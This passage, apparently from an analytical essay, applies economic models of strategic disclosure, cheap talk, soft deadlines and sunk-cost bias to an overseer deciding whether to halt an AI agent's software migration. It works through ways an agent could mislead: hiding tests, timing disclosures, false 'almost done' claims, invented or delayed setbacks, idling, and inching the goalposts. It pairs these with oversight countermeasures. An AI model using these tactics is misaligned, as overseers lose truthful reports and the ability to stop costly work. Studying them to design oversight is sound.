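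If the agent instead gains from stopping early, the prediction is that it discloses everything at once. The overseer knows that the agent is eager to reveal anything that would bring the halt forward, so the overseer responds to silence by waiting for the next disclosure. The agent then has no reason to hold anything back, and it can end up worse off than if it could not disclose anything. Prompt reports of every flaw could therefore come from either an agent that wants to quit or one that shares the overseer's goals.

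Pipetting is also fragile. It leaves the overseer indifferent between reading on and halting immediately, so even a small cost of reading the reports makes halting the better choice. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) shows that persuasion can fail completely when information is costly to produce and process and neither side can commit. The paper notes that if a sender planned to release only enough information to make the receiver barely willing to approve, a receiver who found listening costly would act at once without listening. An engineer supervising twenty agents might likewise act without reading their reports.

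### When informative reports replace commitment

In the cases so far, an agent that cannot commit switches from delayed disclosure to pipetting. A sender who controls all the information can avoid this by releasing it gradually. In *Attention Capture*, Koh and Sanguanmoo attribute this result to how the sender's reports change the receiver's beliefs before the end.

In the first example of waiting, the design has a 30 percent chance of being sound, the payoffs are 10 and −10, and each hour costs 1. Suppose the hours are a trial period, after which the overseer either adopts the new service or halts the project, and the agent cares only about how long the trial lasts. The longest trial the agent can offer is three hours with full disclosure at the end, because the overseer's expected payoff is then 0.3 × 10 − 3 = 0.

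If the agent reports nothing, the overseer reaches the third hour still believing the chance of success is 30 percent. The first three hours cannot be recovered. The agent can now ask for another three hours on the same terms, and the overseer would have as much reason to accept as before, so an overseer who foresees this refuses at the start.

Informative reports solve the agent's problem. Applied to this example, the belief paths that Koh and colleagues derive put the chance of a sound design at either 20 or 80 percent after one hour, at 10 or 90 percent after two, and at 0 or 100 percent after three. At every step the overseer is indifferent between deciding now and waiting for the rest:

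- At 20 percent after one hour, waiting two more hours is worth 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0, the same as halting.
- At 80 percent, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, and adopting the service immediately is worth 8 − 2 = 6 as well.

The three-hour plan is credible because an agent that tried to extend the trial would immediately lose the overseer's attention, as the overseer has no surplus left to exploit. Although the reports are accurate and increasingly decisive, the overseer's average payoff is still 0, the same as from halting at the start. The plan includes occasional reports that reverse the previous one, moving the chance from 10 percent to nearly 90.

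The June 2026 version of the paper by Koh and colleagues shows when an agent needs such reports. The answer depends on how the value of time changes as the task goes on:

- If another hour becomes more valuable to the agent, and no more costly to the overseer, than the hour before, plain "continue" messages are enough. At any moment a conclusive result may arrive, with just enough probability to pay for the wait. In the trial, a 10 percent chance of proving the design sound in the first hour covers that hour's cost, since 0.1 × 10 = 1.
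- If another hour becomes less valuable to the agent and more costly to the overseer, perhaps because a launch date is approaching, the best plan begins with a period in which the overseer makes no decision. A plain "continue" would leave the overseer with a surplus during this period, and the agent would be tempted to use it up by stretching the task. It therefore needs informative interim reports. The decision then falls within a limited window.

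In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2026) find another way to avoid commitment when the receiver can process only a limited amount of information. The sender uses rare but decisive signals, and the receiver stays as uncertain as at the start until one arrives. An AI agent using this strategy would write many updates that don't change the overseer's estimate and, very occasionally, one that settles it.

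These results are compatible with the account of pipetting because they concern a sender who controls all the relevant information. In the model of Orlov and colleagues, the public state moves on its own and the agent cannot reveal its future course. Which analysis fits an AI agent depends on where the overseer gets information. If nearly all of it comes from the agent's reports, the agent can sustain delay without commitment. If the overseer also gets news from build servers, invoices and users, the agent may have to respond to that news by pipetting.

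Outside news can also make the agent hold back before a deadline. *Dynamic Persuasion with Outside Information*, by Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier, studies a sender who wants an offer accepted by a fixed date, like a lawyer hoping to make partner. In the migration, the agent wants the overseer to approve the new service, and pilot users report their experience in the meantime. The overseer sets a high bar early on, because more news is coming, and lowers it as the deadline approaches. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the overseer uncertain and make its case late. But waiting is risky, because good outside news may make the overseer more confident than approval requires, and the agent could have used that extra confidence to win approval for some flawed work.

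If outside news can prove the work sound, the agent always presents its evidence in the first period. If outside news can only prove the work flawed, the agent may hold back when the deadline is near, both sides are patient and the news is moderately accurate. The overseer's payoff drops when the agent switches to holding back, so more accurate reports from pilot users could leave the overseer worse off if they cause this switch.

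### If the agent can hide a test

Orlov and colleagues assume that an agent can choose to remain ignorant but must disclose whatever it learns. Drug companies have a legal duty of this kind, but many don't comply. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite a finding that sponsors reported results on time for only about 41 percent of 4,209 trials. A software agent may find it even easier to hide results, since it can run a test in a temporary folder and mention it only if the work passes.

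In the model of Dai and colleagues, a sender commits to one public experiment, then runs further experiments privately and chooses which outcomes to show. The receiver may not know how many private experiments the sender can run, but if the receiver does know, the freedom to hide results makes no difference. For example, a sender who can run exactly five can make any it doesn't need uninformative, then show all five outcomes to prove that nothing is missing. An overseer could create this situation by giving the agent a fixed, visible number of test runs.

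When the number is unknown, it matters whether the agent would gain from proving the truth after its public test. In the pipetting example it would not, because a migration that passes the test continues anyway. Proving it sound would add nothing, and proving it flawed would end it. Dai and colleagues show that the judge can still be persuaded despite private experiments for the same reason. Pipetting should therefore also still work despite extra hidden tests in that example, where the overseer can only halt or continue.

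A third action can change this. In the paper's main example, the receiver has three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. The receiver takes the action worth 0 if the probability of a good state is below 1/3, the one worth 3 if it is above 2/3, and the one worth 2 otherwise. For the migration, these might be halting it, continuing on a reduced budget and continuing on a full budget. If the overseer thinks the work is equally likely to be good or bad, the agent gets the reduced budget. It could then secretly run a decisive test and show the result only if the work passed, raising its payoff from 2 to 3. The overseer anticipates this and grows suspicious when the agent shows no result. If the overseer is uncertain enough about how many tests the agent can run, the agent gets less in every equilibrium than it would by committing to disclose everything.

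Being able to suppress the public test as well is a larger problem for the agent. In the pipetting example, it would then hide the 20 failures. The overseer would learn nothing from its silence, so the chance of a flaw would stay at 0.6 and the overseer would halt all 100 migrations. Pipetting therefore requires either a result that the agent cannot suppress or a suitable kind of proof. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) shows that proof can be enough. If the receiver has two actions and there are finitely many states, the outcome that a committed sender would choose is also an equilibrium of a game in which the sender cannot commit and can send only verifiable messages.

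For the migration, such a message could be the log of an easy test that every sound design and two in three flawed ones pass. The agent attaches the log whenever it has one. Agents whose designs fail have no log to show, so the overseer halts those 20 migrations and lets the other 80 run, as with pipetting. An agent with a sound design doesn't need to offer stronger proof, because its task already continues. This equilibrium holds only if the overseer accepts the easy test. If the overseer instead treated anything short of conclusive proof as evidence of a flaw, agents with sound designs would supply that proof, provided they could obtain it, and the overseer would halt all 60 flawed migrations.

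## Predicting claims that the work is nearly finished

Although an agent cannot fake a test log that the overseer can reproduce, it can write "almost done" at any time, and the overseer has no way to check that claim when it arrives.

In the running example, a short task needs 5 more hours and a long one needs 13. Once an agent's stake b exceeds about 0.23, it reports that the work is nearly finished whichever kind of task it has, so the report leaves the overseer's belief unchanged at 0.75. A wary overseer halts every task, while a trusting one lets every task run and loses 1 on average.

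More detail doesn't make the claim more credible. "Only the refund module is left" is as easy to write as "almost done", and an agent with a long task will copy whatever wording keeps short tasks running. The wary overseer also loses value, because out of 100 tasks it halts 25 short ones, each worth 5, whose agents have no credible way to say they are nearly finished.

### What gives the claim some meaning

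One possible remedy is to give the agent an aversion to lying. Training might do this by penalising false statements until the agent avoids them even when they would help it. Suppose b is 0.5, so that finishing a long task is worth 3.5 to the agent, and a false claim lowers its payoff by k.

If k is above 3.5, no agent lies. The overseer finishes the short tasks, halts the long ones and gets the full 1.25.

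If lying lowers an agent's payoff by k = 1.4, the agents neither always tell the truth nor always lie in equilibrium. If they were all honest, an agent could gain 3.5 by lying, more than the 1.4 it would lose. If they all lied, the overseer would halt every task, so lying would bring only the loss. In equilibrium, agents lie about five in nine long tasks, the same share as under the agent's best committed rule. This share leaves the overseer indifferent between halting a task described as almost done and letting it run. The overseer lets 40 percent of these tasks run, so the expected gain from a lie equals the loss (0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4).

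The claim now carries some information, but the overseer's average payoff is still 0. Raising k from 0 to 3.4 would let more tasks run without increasing that payoff. In this example, the overseer benefits only when k is high enough to stop the lying altogether.

Navin Kartik's 2009 paper models senders who face a larger penalty for a bigger lie. They inflate their claims, but predictably over much of the range. An agent with nine hours of work left might say seven, and one with seven might say five. An overseer who knows the pattern can add the missing hours back, so these false claims don't mislead them. This correction fails at the favourable end of the scale, where agents with quite different amounts of work left all say "almost done". The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested inflated their claims in a similarly predictable way.

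Trusting overseers make lying more attractive. Suppose k is 1.4 and the agent can't tell whether its overseer is trusting or wary. If more than 40 percent of overseers are trusting, they alone make lying worthwhile, so every agent with a long task lies. The wary overseers halt everything, and the trusting ones lose 1 per task. If fewer than 40 percent are trusting, agents again lie about only five in nine long tasks, and the trusting overseers break even. Having enough wary overseers therefore protects the trusting ones. When lying has no downside for the agent, even one trusting overseer in a hundred gives every agent with a long task a reason to say "almost done". An AI agent that learned to write reports for trusting users may keep making such claims to a wary one.

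Repeated tasks can also make honesty worthwhile. If the agent calls a long task short, the overseer finds out after five hours and can ignore its claims from then on. With b at 0.5 and no penalty for lying, the agent gains 3.5 once from the lie. An honest agent keeps the overseer's trust and gets 7.5 from each short task. One task in four is short, so it averages about 1.9 per task, while an agent that the overseer ignores gets nothing. Honesty is then the better choice if, after each task, there is at least a 65 percent chance of another.

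That calculation assumes the agent cares about later tasks, which may not be true of an AI agent that starts each task with no memory of the last one. Overseers can still keep a record for each model version and stop using any version that misleads them, but this changes the agent's reports only if training has made it act as though being used again mattered.

Concern for reputation does not always keep an adviser honest. In Joel Sobel's 1985 model, a hostile adviser may tell the truth when little is at stake and exploit the trust later. Stephen Morris showed in 2001 that a well-meaning adviser may avoid an accurate statement because a biased adviser would say the same thing. By analogy, an honest agent might hesitate to say "almost done" even when it is.

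### False status reports in software projects

Exaggerated completion rates are common enough in software projects to have a name, the "ninety percent" syndrome, which *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* traces to a 1988 publication by Abdel-Hamid. *Lying on Software Projects* (Glass, Rost and Matook, 2008) describes a 2006 survey of software practitioners in which 86 percent of respondents had encountered lying. Lying was most common in estimates and status reports, and respondents said this kind occurred on about half of projects. They also said that developers often knew about a lie when management did not.

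The 86 percent is the share of respondents who had met such a lie at least once, so it doesn't show how often reports were false. It also depends on what respondents remembered and were willing to admit. A study described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* comes closer to measuring how often reports mislead. It reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers and found that they wrote biased reports 60 percent of the time. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 information-systems professionals in government agencies, found bias more likely on projects that were large, important and lacking in controls.

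A pure cheap-talk model explains these findings poorly, because a manager gains nothing from an inflated report that nobody believes. A model with both trusting and wary readers fits them better. But employees also have careers to protect and superiors to fear, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an AI agent would overclaim. Estimating that rate requires measurements on the agents themselves.

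Closer scrutiny may not produce more honest reports. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes projects in which teams thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and began to report defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny. The calculations above leave out this reaction because they hold the agent's stake and its cost of lying fixed.

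### Advice about when to stop

The agent in the running example wants every long task to run to the end. Cheap talk can be more informative when the agent eventually wants to stop, but later than the overseer does. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) gives the example of a plant manager who knows the plant's prospects but would prefer to close it later because he would have to relocate.

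Their model has the same form as the halting option studied by Orlov and colleagues, except that the agent can only talk. Halting is again worth θX − I, where X might be the volume of payments passing through the new service. The agent now knows θ, the severity of the flaw, from the start. Suppose the cost of halting, I, is 1 for the overseer and 1.5 for the agent, and β is again 2. The overseer would like to halt when X reaches 2/θ, and the agent at 3/θ. For a flaw of severity 0.6, these levels are 3.33 and 5.

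The agent recommends continuing until X reaches 5 and then recommends a halt. The overseer can then work out that θ is 0.6 and that it should have halted at 3.33. Since that point has passed and waiting longer would only make things worse, the overseer follows the advice. The agent has no reason to mislead because honest advice already gets it the halting date it wants.

The overseer waits for the agent's advice only while the agent's information is valuable enough to justify the delay. Suppose every severity between 0.15 and 1 is equally likely. The overseer then waits for advice until X reaches 6.67 and halts if none has come. By that point only severities below 0.45 are still possible, and learning which one is true no longer justifies waiting. If severity can only lie between 0.5 and 1, the overseer has less to learn, so it ignores the agent and halts when X reaches 2.67. Grenadier and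 colleagues prove that, when the agent favours a late stop, an overseer who listens and then decides does as well as one who could commit in advance to any threshold rule of this type.

The result does not extend to an agent that wants to stop early. If such an agent recommends a halt at the moment it prefers, the overseer learns that waiting would be better and waits. The agent therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and the overseer learns only part of what the agent knows. If the same agent could provide verifiable evidence, it would disclose everything at once. When an agent tends to give up early, the overseer should probably ask for logs rather than its opinion.

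### Demanding progress by a deadline

An overseer who cannot check an agent's claim can still decide in advance how to respond to it. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, work out the best such arrangement for a two-stage project. The overseer corresponds to their principal, who funds the project and can end it.

Suppose the migration needs a design that moves customer accounts without interrupting payments, and then a working service built on that design. Only the agent knows when it has found the design, but both sides can see when the service works. Each stage takes 10 hours of work on average, and the chance of a breakthrough in the next hour is the same however long the agent has been trying. The finished service is worth 100 and each hour costs 1. The agent can also idle, making no progress but gaining a private benefit of 0.5 an hour.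 The overseer pays the agent for completion and can commit to every term of the contract.

If the migration needed only one breakthrough, a fixed deadline and a reward that fell over time would be enough, and the overseer would need no reports. When it needs two, an agent that still has no design gives up shortly before a fixed deadline. Its chance of making both breakthroughs is 1.8 percent with two hours left and 0.5 percent with one hour left. Halving the remaining time divides the chance of success by almost four but only halves the gain from idling.

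The overseer would like to end the task when such an agent gives up. But if the agent must, under the contract, report a design by then or be stopped, an agent without a design will claim to have one and idle until the final deadline.

One way to remove the incentive to lie is to pay an agent that admits it has no design as much as it would have gained by idling. The overseer then saves the running costs, but also gives up on a project that might still have succeeded. The best contract uses a soft deadline instead:

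1. Before the soft deadline, the overseer asks for no reports. If the agent finishes, it receives a reward that is larger the earlier it finishes.
2. At the soft deadline, the overseer asks whether the agent has found the design.
3. If the agent says "yes", it gets a short final period in which to finish.
4. If it says "no", it goes on probation. The clock for the final period stops, and the overseer ends the task at random, with the same chance in every hour. If the agent reports a design before that happens, it gets the same final period as in step 3.

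With the numbers above, Green and Taylor's formulas give a soft deadline of about 29 hours and a final period of about 13 hours. During probation, the chance of termination is about 7 percent an hour. About 92 percent of projects finish. The overseer's expected payoff is about 52, compared with 80 if the agent always worked and needed no incentive.

An agent without a design gains nothing by lying. If it says "yes" and idles through the final period, it gets 13 hours of idling. If it says "no" and idles on probation, random termination also gives it 13 hours on average. Telling the truth also improves its chance of finishing, as the next table shows for an agent that keeps working:

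| The agent's true position | Chance of finishing if it says "yes" | Chance of finishing if it says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| It has found the design | 73% | 57% |
| It has not found the design | 38% | 42% |

An agent that already has a design needs only one more breakthrough, so it prefers a short but certain period to the risk of termination. An agent without a design needs two breakthroughs and is unlikely to make both in 13 hours, so it does better on probation, where the clock for the second stage has not started.

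Green and Taylor know of no funding body that announces random deadlines, but they point out that grant rules are often vague about what happens when a progress report is late. The US National Science Foundation, for example, reserved the right to withhold payments after a specified date, which resembles a soft deadline more than a fixed one.

The overseer can do better still by making it slightly burdensome to report progress after the soft deadline, for instance by requiring paperwork. This works even if a false report is as burdensome as a true one. The burden reduces the temptation to lie for every agent that reaches the soft deadline without a design, while many honest agents finish earlier and never face it. A large burden does more harm than good, because the overseer has to compensate the honest agents who do face it. An AI agent may not mind paperwork, so deducting some of its remaining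 running time might work better.

Green and Taylor show that the overseer is worse off overall when the agent doesn't know how far it has got, even though the agent then has nothing to lie about. In the software case, the overseer could keep the agent from knowing by withholding the results of the design tests. An agent that doesn't know it is behind is easier to motivate, because it doesn't give up near the deadline. But nobody can then tell which projects are stuck, so random termination would also end some that had already reached the second stage. Green and Taylor also find that splitting a task into two stages is worthwhile even when only the agent can see where the first one ends, and that the overseer does best when the first stage is somewhat harder than the second.

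### Invented and postponed setbacks

In that model, the agent cannot lose a design once it has found one. Real projects can go backwards, which gives an agent a new excuse each time. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) studies a contractor that can use setbacks to hide idle time because no one else observes them. The contractor may invent a setback, or idle for a while after a real one before reporting it.

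Suppose the agent completes the migration once it has worked for 10 hours without a setback, such as discovering that a library is incompatible. After every setback, it must start over. The overseer sets a time budget and pays a bonus for finishing early. As long as at least 10 hours remain, the only consequence of a setback is lost time.

If a setback occurs with only 6 hours left, the agent cannot finish within the budget. With a fixed deadline, it would idle for those 6 hours. If reporting a setback always earned an extension, it could keep reporting setbacks and idle forever. The overseer therefore chooses at random between cancelling the project and restoring the budget to 10 hours. A 60 percent chance of an extension is just enough to make the agent report honestly, because a 60 percent chance of 10 hours is worth as much to it as 6 certain hours of idling. In the 2021 version of the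 paper, Feng and colleagues show that a contract that only just removes the reason to delay reporting setbacks also removes the reason to invent them.

Overruns have no upper limit, because the agent may have another late setback after each extension. Suppose setbacks arrive once every 10 hours on average and the initial budget is 10 hours. Each attempt then has a 37 percent chance of ending in completion, a 37 percent chance of ending in an extension and a 26 percent chance of ending in cancellation. About one project in 20 receives at least three extensions. Overall, 58 percent of projects finish and the other 42 percent produce nothing. The agent in this example works and reports honestly throughout, so a long overrun followed by cancellation is not in itself evidence of false reports.

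The overseer has to carry out the cancellations even though an extension would be worth more at that moment. If no outsider can verify the random choice, the overseer will cancel only when cancelling and extending are worth the same to it, and this requires the agent to idle after some extensions. Feng and colleagues find that the overseer then grants a longer initial budget, even though the project is worth less, because the longer budget makes a late setback less likely. The operator of an AI agent may be able to avoid the problem by having a separate program draw the random outcome and enforce it.

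### What could replace payments and hidden effort

Both contracts assume a contractor that works only for pay and can secretly spend the budget on something else. They also assume that the project is worth finishing from the outset, so the overseer ends it only to discourage idling and would need no reports from a contractor that always worked. In the running example, however, the overseer wants to halt a long task because finishing it costs more than it is worth. Neither contract addresses an agent that works steadily on such a task but still has a reason to say "almost done".

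Soft deadlines are therefore relevant to an AI agent mainly if it can spend its hours on something other than the task. It could repeat tests it has already passed, tidy code that nobody asked it to change, or use its computing budget for another goal. The overseer would have to observe a particular agent to find out whether it does any of this, but may see more of its activity than a sponsor sees of a contractor's day. An activity log that showed idle hours would remove much of the need for a soft deadline, even if the overseer could not judge the design itself.

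The payments are harder to replace. Suppose the agent in the two-stage example is unpaid and cares only about how long it runs. Answering "yes" gives it up to 13 hours, and answering "no" gives it 13 hours on average. It is indifferent between the two answers whether or not it has a design, so the schedule removes its reason to lie but leaves it with no reason to tell the truth or to finish.

A developer could supply that reason by rewarding completion in training, with more reward for finishing early. In the economic models, the overseer keeps payments low because they reduce its own payoff. Training rewards don't reduce the developer's payoff, so a developer could make them larger than the models recommend. But the agent would have to learn during training that soft deadlines exist and that the overseer enforces them. A schedule introduced only at deployment might have little effect on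 an agent that had never seen a task end at random.

An agent may also want to finish for its own reasons, perhaps because its training rewarded completed tasks. The chances in the table then give it a reason to answer truthfully without any extra reward. Many agents may want both to finish and to keep running. Such an agent might find a design, say "yes" and then spend most of the final period on other things, depending on how much it values completion compared with another hour of running.

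## Predicting how work already done keeps a task running

The hours the agent has already spent on the migration are gone, so an overseer deciding whether to halt it should consider only the hours still to come. Past work can still keep a task running in two ways. It may have reduced the work that remains, which gives even a perfectly rational overseer a better reason to continue. Or the overseer may be reluctant to abandon something that has already taken a lot of work, even when the rest isn't worth doing. An agent with a stake in continuing can exploit either effect, but it would write different reports for each.

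### How a long task becomes worth finishing

In the running example, a long task takes 13 hours and its result is worth 10, so an overseer who knew its length would never start it. After three hours, only ten remain, and the overseer lets the task finish under the usual tie-breaking rule. The table shows how the overseer's position changes hour by hour.

| Hours worked | Hours left on a long task | Value of finishing a task known to be long | Highest chance of a long task at which the overseer continues |
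|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | −3 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 12 | −2 | 75% |
| 2 | 11 | −1 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

At the start, an overseer who thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the task is long will halt it. If the task has already run for an hour, an overseer with the same belief will let it continue. From hour 3, the overseer will not halt the task, whatever they learn about its length.

Ely and Szydlowski worked out how an informed party can best use work already done to keep a worker going. The first disclosure gives the worker enough hope that the task is short for him to start. If the task is long, he finds out only after he has done enough that the remaining work is worth finishing. He then completes a task he would never have started had he known its length. Ely and Szydlowski call this moving the goalposts.

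In the migration, the agent's first disclosure follows the committed rule described earlier. At the outset, it admits the length of four in nine long tasks, which leaves the overseer just willing to let all the others run. The agent says nothing more about length until hour 3. After that it can be fully open about it, because the overseer will let the long tasks finish anyway.

A later review would find nothing wrong with the overseer's decision at hour 3, because by then finishing is worth as much as halting. The overseer loses 3 on each long task because of the first three hours, when it would still have halted the task if it had known the truth.

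If agents behave this way, their admissions that a task is bigger than expected should cluster just after the point where admitting it could no longer get the task stopped. But an honest agent may also discover late that a task is long, since many problems appear only during the work. One way to tell the two apart is to change the value of the finished service. If it were worth 8 instead of 10, an honest report could still get the task stopped until hour 5, when 8 hours remain. Strategic admissions should move to that later hour, while the timing of real discoveries should stay the same.

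The effect also depends on a halt destroying the work. Suppose each completed hour leaves modules worth 0.5 to the company even if the overseer halts the task. At hour 6, finishing a long task is worth 10 − 7 = 3 and halting it is also worth 6 × 0.5 = 3, so the truth would matter for six hours instead of three.

### Sudden and gradual goalposts

In the running example, tests show when the migration is finished. Liu points out in *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (2021) that the worker in Ely and Szydlowski's model cannot tell when the task is finished, and the informed party may keep the worker busy after it is complete. An AI agent could do something similar by polishing a service that already works. If half of all tasks were long, an overseer who let every task run would gain 1 on average. A committed agent could take that gain for itself by leaving each short task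 running for two hours after it was done.

Hidden completion makes the sudden version of moving the goalposts hard to sustain. After the agent's first message, the overseer expects to gain 0 from letting the task run. One hour later, that hour's cost is past, so continuing is worth 1 more than halting, and after two hours it is worth 2 more. The agent is then tempted to use up this margin by letting short tasks run past hour 5 before reporting them finished. An overseer who foresees this expects a loss and halts every task at the start.

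Koh and colleagues call the sudden version "teleporting" the goalposts. They show that an agent without long-term commitment does better by "inching" them, changing the overseer's belief a little at a time. As in the earlier three-hour trial, this leaves no margin for the agent to exploit later. The tasks still run as long as under the original plan, so neither side's payoff changes.

In the running example, the agent therefore confirms some of the short tasks each hour. Out of 100 tasks, 25 are short, and the agent has confirmed about 11 of them by hour 1, 19 by hour 2 and all 25 by hour 3. For an overseer who has received no confirmation, the chance that the task is long rises from 62.5 percent to 75, then 87.5, then 100 (last column of the table). Each hour's work makes finishing just attractive enough to offset the higher chance of a long task, so the overseer never quite has a reason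 to halt. An overseer who has received a confirmation knows that the task will end at hour 5, and the agent can no longer prolong it.

The agent still has to commit to the rule for its next report. Koh and colleagues prove that a plan requiring only this commitment exists when the number of reporting dates is finite, as with hourly messages. For continuous reporting, they prove that the agent can come arbitrarily close to such a plan.

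An overseer would see teleporting as one unwelcome surprise at hour 3, and inching as an estimate that slips a little with every report, much like ordinary delay on a software project. An overseer who watches only for sudden announcements would therefore miss inching, which needs less commitment than teleporting.

### When later disclosure beats immediate disclosure

Some tasks don't get closer to completion with each hour of work. An agent looking for the cause of a rare crash may be no closer to finding it after ten failed attempts. Liu studies tasks of this kind, in which both sides can see when the work is done but only one knows how much the result will be worth. He asks when the informed party gains by disclosing information during the work, not only at the start.

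Suppose each hour of searching lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 and has a 10 percent chance of success, so the search takes 10 hours on average. Fixing the crash is worth 20 if it affects many customers and 5 if it affects few. Running the search to the end has an expected payoff of 10 for an important crash and −5 for a minor one. The overseer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the crash is important, and the agent knows whether it is. Without further information, the overseer's expected payoff from running the search is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, so the overseer halts it.

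The agent has two ways to keep more searches running:

- It can disclose immediately, admitting half of the minor crashes at the outset. The overseer then lets the other half run to the end, along with all the important ones.
- It can wait about 6.9 hours and then reveal the truth about every search that is still running. The overseer lets all of them run until then, and afterwards continues only the important ones.

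Both plans give the overseer an average payoff of 0 and lead the agent to fix half of the minor crashes. But under the second plan it fixes them within the first 6.9 hours, while under the first some searches last much longer. The agent is indifferent between the plans if it and the overseer treat all hours alike, but it prefers to wait if it cares more than the overseer about getting results early.

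Liu proves the general version of this result. When the passage of time reveals nothing about the task's value, later disclosure beats immediate disclosure if and only if the informed party is less patient than the decision-maker. In that case, the informed party does best to stay silent for as long as the decision-maker will tolerate and then reveal everything at once. He notes that economists usually assume the opposite, that the principal is more patient than the agent. It is unclear which assumption suits an AI system. Training that gives less weight to later rewards might produce an impatient agent, but this is a guess.

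Liu's other condition concerns what the overseer infers from silence. If fixes for important crashes tend to arrive sooner, every hour without success is evidence that the crash is minor. With success rates of 20 percent an hour for important crashes and 10 percent for minor ones, the odds that the crash is important halve in about seven hours. An overseer who hears nothing more will eventually give up on some important searches too, so the agent gains from disclosing later, however patient it is.

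A patient agent counters the growing pessimism by admitting minor crashes at a rate of 10 percent an hour, the difference between the two success rates. An overseer who hears no admission then keeps the same belief from hour to hour. If the overseer starts out confident, the agent admits nothing until that confidence has worn down. An impatient agent again prefers a single full disclosure at the latest possible date. If important crashes take longer to fix, silence makes the overseer more hopeful, and only the agent's impatience can make later disclosure worthwhile.

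The migration is different because its work accumulates. In that case, an overseer would tolerate an hour and forty minutes of silence if the agent then revealed which tasks were long and the overseer halted those. This plan gives the agent 250 hours of running time across 100 tasks. The plan that moves the goalposts gives it about 667 hours, because long tasks run to the end. An agent that cares only about running time would have to value each hour about 38 percent less than the one before to prefer the plan with early halts.

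### When the overseer counts what is already spent

The overseer has so far ignored sunk costs. Suppose instead that half of the sunk cost counts in favour of continuing. At hour 2, a long task needs 11 more hours for a result worth 10, so finishing it is worth −1. Half of the two hours already spent adds 1, which makes finishing look as good as halting. The truth therefore stops mattering at hour 2 instead of hour 3. In general, if a share k of the sunk cost counts, the truth stops mattering after 3/(1 + k) hours, or 1.5 hours when all of it counts.

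The bias can make an overseer worse off even when an agent keeps its promise to reveal information later. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that a task is long, and the agent will truthfully reveal its length at hour 2. If the overseer expects to halt a long task at that point, starting is worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.1, so the task begins. But at hour 2 the bias leads the overseer to let a long task continue, which makes the average payoff 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.6.

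The bias also affects tasks on which past work has achieved nothing. Suppose an agent is searching for a bug, and the overseer learns that each hour has only a 5 percent chance of success. The search will take another 20 hours on average, for a fix worth 10 hours of work. An unbiased overseer halts it, however long it has already run. An overseer who counts half of the hours already worked in favor of continuing lets the search go on if it has run for 20 hours or more.

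An agent facing an unbiased overseer would therefore emphasise how little work remains. If the overseer is biased, the agent could also gain by mentioning how much work it has already done. A sentence such as "After 40 hours of work, we have ruled out most of the obvious causes" could serve either purpose, so a single report may not show which kind of overseer the agent has learned to write for.

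### Experiments on people

In Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment, as Barkett, Long and Kröger describe it in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), participants played a financial executive who gave $10 million of research money to one of two divisions. They then learned whether that division had done well or badly over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two. Other participants inherited the first decision from a predecessor. People were most likely to keep backing the original division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. This suggests that the engineer who launched the agent would find it harder to halt the migration than would a colleague who took over halfway through.

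Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer isolated the effect of money already spent in 1985. In one of their studies, a theatre gave a discount to randomly chosen buyers of season tickets. Those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, although all of them held the same ticket. In 2014 the Many Labs project, a large replication effort, found a small effect in a hypothetical version. People said how likely they were to attend a football game in freezing weather with a ticket they had either paid for or received free.

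Many sunk-cost scenarios, however, describe a project that has used most of its budget and is also nearly complete. A participant who chooses to continue may be responding to how little work remains. In 1993, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied spending and completion separately and found that willingness to continue depended much more on how close the project was to completion than on how much money had been spent.

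The overseer can usually check the hours already spent but has to take the agent's word for how much work is left. If people respond mainly to nearness to completion, an unverifiable claim of "90 percent done" would do more to keep a task running than an accurate account of the hours spent. Some behaviour that looks like the sunk-cost bias may then be a reasonable response to a misleading report.

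### When attention to past costs is reasonable

Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argued in 2010 that people often have good reasons to take sunk costs into account. One reason is that past spending can carry information about the future. Suppose a bug has 20 equally likely causes, and checking each takes an hour. At the start, the agent needs 10.5 hours on average to find the cause, so a fix worth 10 hours of work isn't worth pursuing. After it has ruled out 15 causes, it needs only 3 more hours on average. An overseer who let the agent continue because too much had been done to stop would be making the right decision.

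Past effort can also suggest that the agent is less likely to succeed. If the bug might not be on the agent's list, each failed check makes it more likely that it isn't. Past effort is therefore a useful guide only if the overseer knows what kind of search the agent is conducting, and the agent is often the one who describes it.

McAfee and colleagues also point to limited budgets and reputation. A company that has spent most of its money on one migration may not be able to afford another approach, which makes halting less attractive than it was at the start. Someone known for finishing projects may find it easier to get others to cooperate on the next one. Reputation is more likely to matter for the engineer than for the AI agent, because the engineer's colleagues may see a halt as an admission of a bad decision. But then continuing may be good for the engineer without being good for the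 company.

None of this justifies continuing in the earlier example, where the overseer expected to halt the task at hour 2 and then didn't. The overseer had all the information, faced no budget limit, and had no reputation to protect, yet the remaining work still cost more than it was worth.

### Language models in the overseer's place

A company might have a second AI system read the reports and decide whether to halt the agent. Whether this system would share the human bias seems to depend on how researchers test for it.

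Barkett and colleagues ran Staw's experiment on o4-mini, an OpenAI model released in 2025. When the division the model had funded did badly, the model gave that division an average of $4.65 million of the second $20 million, compared with $14.41 million when the division did well. A model that had inherited the first decision gave a failing division slightly more, $5.18 million. Being responsible for the first decision thus slightly reduced how much the model gave a failing division, the reverse of what Staw found in people.

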